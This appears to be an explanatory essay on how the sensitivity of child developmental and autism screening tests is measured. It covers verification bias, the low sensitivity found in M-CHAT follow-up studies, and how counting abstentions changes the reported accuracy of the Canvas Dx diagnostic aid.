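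The standard is lower partly because doctors screen children repeatedly. Drotar, Stancin and Dworkin (2008), in *Pediatric Developmental Screening*, consider repeated screening more accurate than a single assessment. If a test finds 70 percent of delays each time and its misses are independent, three rounds find 97 percent. But as with antigen tests, screening may miss the same children each time, for example because their delay is mild or their parents see nothing unusual.

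Another reason is that development is hard to measure. Cairney and colleagues compared the NDDS, a checklist for parents, with the Bayley Scales, which trained examiners administer. Under the published Bayley cut-offs, 27 percent of children under one counted as mildly delayed but 5 percent of those aged two or three, so the researchers calculated new cut-offs from their own sample. With these, the number of children aged three or under with a mild delay rose from 103 to 175, and the checklist's sensitivity fell from 59 to 50 percent, although the parents' answers had not changed. When 111 parents filled in the checklist again two weeks later, 25 got a different result.

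Lipkin and Macias add that some children whom a test wrongly flags are below average in development and may benefit from other help. This is a good reason to tolerate false alarms, but it supports lowering the cut-off, which raises sensitivity.

The best argument for accepting 70 percent sensitivity is that doctors do much worse without a test. In 2003, *Contemporary Pediatrics* reported that they detected and referred fewer than 30 percent of children with developmental or behavioural problems before kindergarten. However, *Should We Consider Alternatives to Universal Well-Child Behavioral-Developmental Screening?* questions whether 70 to 80 percent is good enough and warns that tests miss more cases in ordinary clinics. An appraisal for the UK National Screening Committee found no simple, precise and validated test for developmental screening.

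General questionnaires often have sensitivities below 70 percent. Cairney and colleagues assessed every child in their study, regardless of the checklist result, and found sensitivities from 29 to 68 percent. A Commonwealth Fund table (2008) lists a sensitivity of 75 percent, from a 1997 study, for the Ages and Stages Questionnaire (ASQ), a widely used alternative. *Screening for developmental delay at 18 months using the Infant Toddler Checklist* cites later studies that found 35 and 41 percent. Severe delays are easier to detect. *Survey of Well-being of Young Children* describes a comparison in which three questionnaires, including the ASQ, detected 60.0, 73.7 and 78.9 percent of them.

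### Missed children whom nobody counts

To calculate sensitivity correctly, researchers must find out which of the unflagged children have the condition. Suppose 100 children have autism and a questionnaire flags 80 of them. If the researchers assess every flagged child but find only 10 of the 20 the questionnaire missed, they will count 90 cases and report a sensitivity of 80 ÷ 90, or 89 percent, instead of the true 80 percent.

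The error is larger for a weaker test. If the questionnaire flags only 40 of the 100 and the researchers again discover 10 of those it missed, they report 40 ÷ 50, or 80 percent. In general, with *s* for the true sensitivity and *d* for the share of missed cases that researchers discover:

reported sensitivity = *s* ÷ (*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*))

Statisticians call this verification bias. It has little effect on specificity, because the undiscovered cases are few compared with the number of healthy children. It does not affect the positive predictive value if every flagged child is assessed.

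*Autism screening at 18 months of age* reports that the Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (CHAT), one of the first autism screening tests, looked promising at first because a high share of the children it flagged had autism. But six years later, it turned out to have identified only 38 percent of the children with an autism diagnosis.

The Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (M-CHAT) replaced it. *Screening for autistic spectrum disorder in early childhood* explains that parents of children aged 16 to 30 months answer 23 questions, or 20 in the revised version (M-CHAT-R), about behaviors such as pretend play. Some versions add a follow-up interview with the parents to check positive results. *Tools for early screening of autism spectrum disorders in primary health care* reports that this interview raised the American version's positive predictive value from 11 to 65 percent. The same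 review found that 42 of 53 published sensitivities for autism questionnaires were above 70 percent.

Verification bias does not explain every high figure. Parikh and Ozonoff (2023), in *Single and Repeat Screening with the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers-Revised*, followed 135 toddlers who had an autistic sibling and assessed all of them at 18, 24 and 36 months. Sensitivity and specificity were between 75 and 95 percent, which they describe as consistent with earlier research. But the toddlers' parents already had an autistic child, so they may have recognised the signs more readily than most parents.

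### The Philadelphia study and its successors

Researchers can estimate how many autistic children a screening tool misses by waiting for later diagnoses, as breast screening programmes do with cancers that appear later. Guthrie, Wallis and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network*, followed children from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's clinics until they were four to eight years old. HealthDay (2019) reports that the study included 25,999 children who had a routine visit at 16 to 26 months, and that 91 percent of them were screened with the M-CHAT and its follow-up interview.

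The questionnaire's sensitivity was 38.8 percent and its specificity 94.9 percent. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), only 14.6 percent of the flagged children had autism, and 7.7 percent of the flagged girls. These figures imply that about 2.2 percent of all the children had autism. Among 10,000 such children, the questionnaire would flag 85 of the 220 with autism, miss the other 135, and wrongly flag about 500 without it. If the researchers had found only 21 of the 135 missed cases, they would have reported a sensitivity of 80 percent.

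*Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data* compares these results with two other large follow-up studies, one by Carbone and colleagues and one by Schjølberg and colleagues. *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population*, published in 2026, studied children who were born very premature or seriously ill.

| Study | Sensitivity | Specificity |
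|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, one screening | 38.8% | 94.9% |
| Philadelphia, repeated screening | 49.6% | 93.7% |
| Carbone and colleagues | 33.1% | 97.8% |
| Schjølberg and colleagues, M-CHAT | 31.2% | 92.5% |
| Schjølberg and colleagues, M-CHAT-R | 27.6% | 94.9% |
| High-risk newborns | 62.4% | 91.2% |

Repeated screening helped less than the defence of the convention assumes. If misses at two screenings had been independent, sensitivity would have risen from 38.8 to about 63 percent. It rose only to 49.6 percent, although some children may have had only one screening. Even among the high-risk newborns, the upper confidence limit for sensitivity was 69.7 percent, just below the convention's 70 percent minimum.

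These figures may be low partly because some children showed few signs at the age of two, so no questionnaire could have identified them then. Clinics also used the test imperfectly. *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway* reports that doctors in the study by Carbone's team routinely left out the follow-up interview. The true sensitivity may be even lower, because a positive result prompts an assessment, so children whom the test missed may be less likely to have a diagnosis on record.

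A minimum of 70 percent would exclude the M-CHAT from general screening, but doctors might then use nothing in its place. *Quantitative Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (Q-CHAT)* notes that no existing autism questionnaire, used once, reaches 80 percent on both measures. In Philadelphia, autistic children whom the M-CHAT flagged were diagnosed about seven months earlier than those it missed, and in the study by Carbone's team they were diagnosed ten months earlier. Part of that difference is probably because the flagged children's autism was more obvious. PolicyLab, the Philadelphia hospital's research centre, advises doctors to keep using the M-CHAT while remembering that it misses children. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that judges the evidence for screening, found too little evidence to recommend for or against autism screening, but the AAP still recommends it.

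### A tool that may decline to answer

Cognoa's Canvas Dx is a machine-learning program that helps doctors diagnose autism. It is for children aged 18 to 72 months whose development already worries someone, so it is used at a later stage than the M-CHAT. The program combines a parent's questionnaire, an analyst's assessment of home videos and a doctor's questionnaire into a score. A score above an upper threshold gives a positive result, a score below a lower threshold gives a negative result, and a score between the two gives no result.

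The FDA authorised Cognoa's autism diagnosis aid in 2021 after a study of 425 children, in which specialists diagnosed autism in 122. Innolitics lists the targets as a positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) above 65 percent and a negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) above 85 percent. The program met both easily, with 63 of 78 positive results and 56 of 57 negative results correct. Neither target limited how often the program could decline to answer, and there was no target for sensitivity.

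The device gave an answer for only 135 of the 425 children, or 32 percent. It identified 63 of the 64 autistic children in this group, a sensitivity of 98.4 percent. The FDA announced that the device made an accurate determination in 98.4 percent of patients with the condition, but this is true only of those who got an answer. The other 58 autistic children got no answer, and counting them as not found lowers the sensitivity to 63 of 122, or 51.6 percent.

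| How the 290 children without a result count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.4% (63 of 64) | 78.9% (56 of 71) |
| As not flagged | 51.6% (63 of 122) | 95.0% (288 of 303) |
| As flagged | 99.2% (121 of 122) | 18.5% (56 of 303) |

A developmental test's measured sensitivity depends partly on how unclear results are counted, as it does in eye screening when photographs are unreadable. *Accuracy of the Denver-II in developmental screening* reported that counting questionable and untestable results as normal raised that older test's specificity from 43 to 80 percent but reduced its sensitivity to 56 percent.

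A weak tool can meet a sensitivity floor if it is allowed to return no result for some children. Suppose a program finds 70 of 100 autistic children when it must return a result for every child. Its developer then lets it return no result for the 30 whose scores are closest to the cut-off, of whom it had found 5 and missed 25. The program now finds 65 of the remaining 70, or 93 percent. It meets an 80 percent floor but identifies five fewer autistic children than before.

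The argument for letting the program withhold a result is that a guess can do more harm than no answer. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* explains that the program abstains when it cannot make a highly predictive determination. A false negative may persuade a doctor to stop looking, whereas a child with no result can still see a specialist, as would have happened without the program. This argument is convincing for a diagnostic aid, provided that the child doesn't lose a place in the specialist's queue while the doctor waits for the program. The FDA lists a missing result among the possible causes of a delayed diagnosis.

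Later versions give definite results more often. Cognoa adjusted the thresholds for this purpose in 2023, according to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review, reports that 63.0 percent of 254 children got a definite result after the product went on sale, with a positive predictive value of 92.4 percent and a negative predictive value of 97.6 percent. The rise in positive predictive value from 81 to 92 percent is not strong evidence that the program improved, because autism seems to have been more common among the children who got a result. The figures imply that about 69 percent of them had autism, compared with 47 percent in the original study. At 69 percent, the original accuracy would have given a positive predictive value of about 91 percent.

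Sensitivity among all 254 children depends on how many of the 94 without an answer had autism. If half did, the program found about 70 percent of the autistic children.

*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (2026) describes how the program now also sorts children without a definite result into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism. This gives doctors more information. But if they stop investigating children in the low category, it becomes a negative result in practice, and autistic children placed there should count as misses.

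### What a floor would have to specify

A sensitivity floor has to specify how researchers will find missed cases. They can assess every child, as Cairney and colleagues did, or follow all of them to a stated age. A cheaper method is to assess a random sample of the unflagged children and scale up the result. Among 10,000 children like those in Philadelphia, about 9,400 would be unflagged, and a random tenth of them would include about 14 with autism. Multiplying by ten gives 140 missed cases, close to the true 135. With so few cases in the sample, the estimated sensitivity could fall anywhere from about 25 to 55 percent, but that whole range is below 70 percent.

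A minimum sensitivity target also has to include children who get no result in the calculation and set a minimum share who must get one, as the trial of the eye-screening program IDx-DR did. For autism diagnosis aids, the FDA requires the labelling to report performance measures and explain how the company chose the cut-offs, but it sets no minimum for sensitivity or for the share of children who get a result.

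As with unreadable eye photographs, children without a result should count as flagged if they all go on to a specialist, and as not flagged if they go home. The same choice has to apply to sensitivity and specificity, so that a developer cannot take the better figure from each. In its original study, Canvas Dx would have failed a requirement of at least 70 percent on both measures under either choice. Sensitivity was 51.6 percent and specificity 95.0 percent if the children without a result went home, and 99.2 and 18.5 percent if they all saw a specialist.
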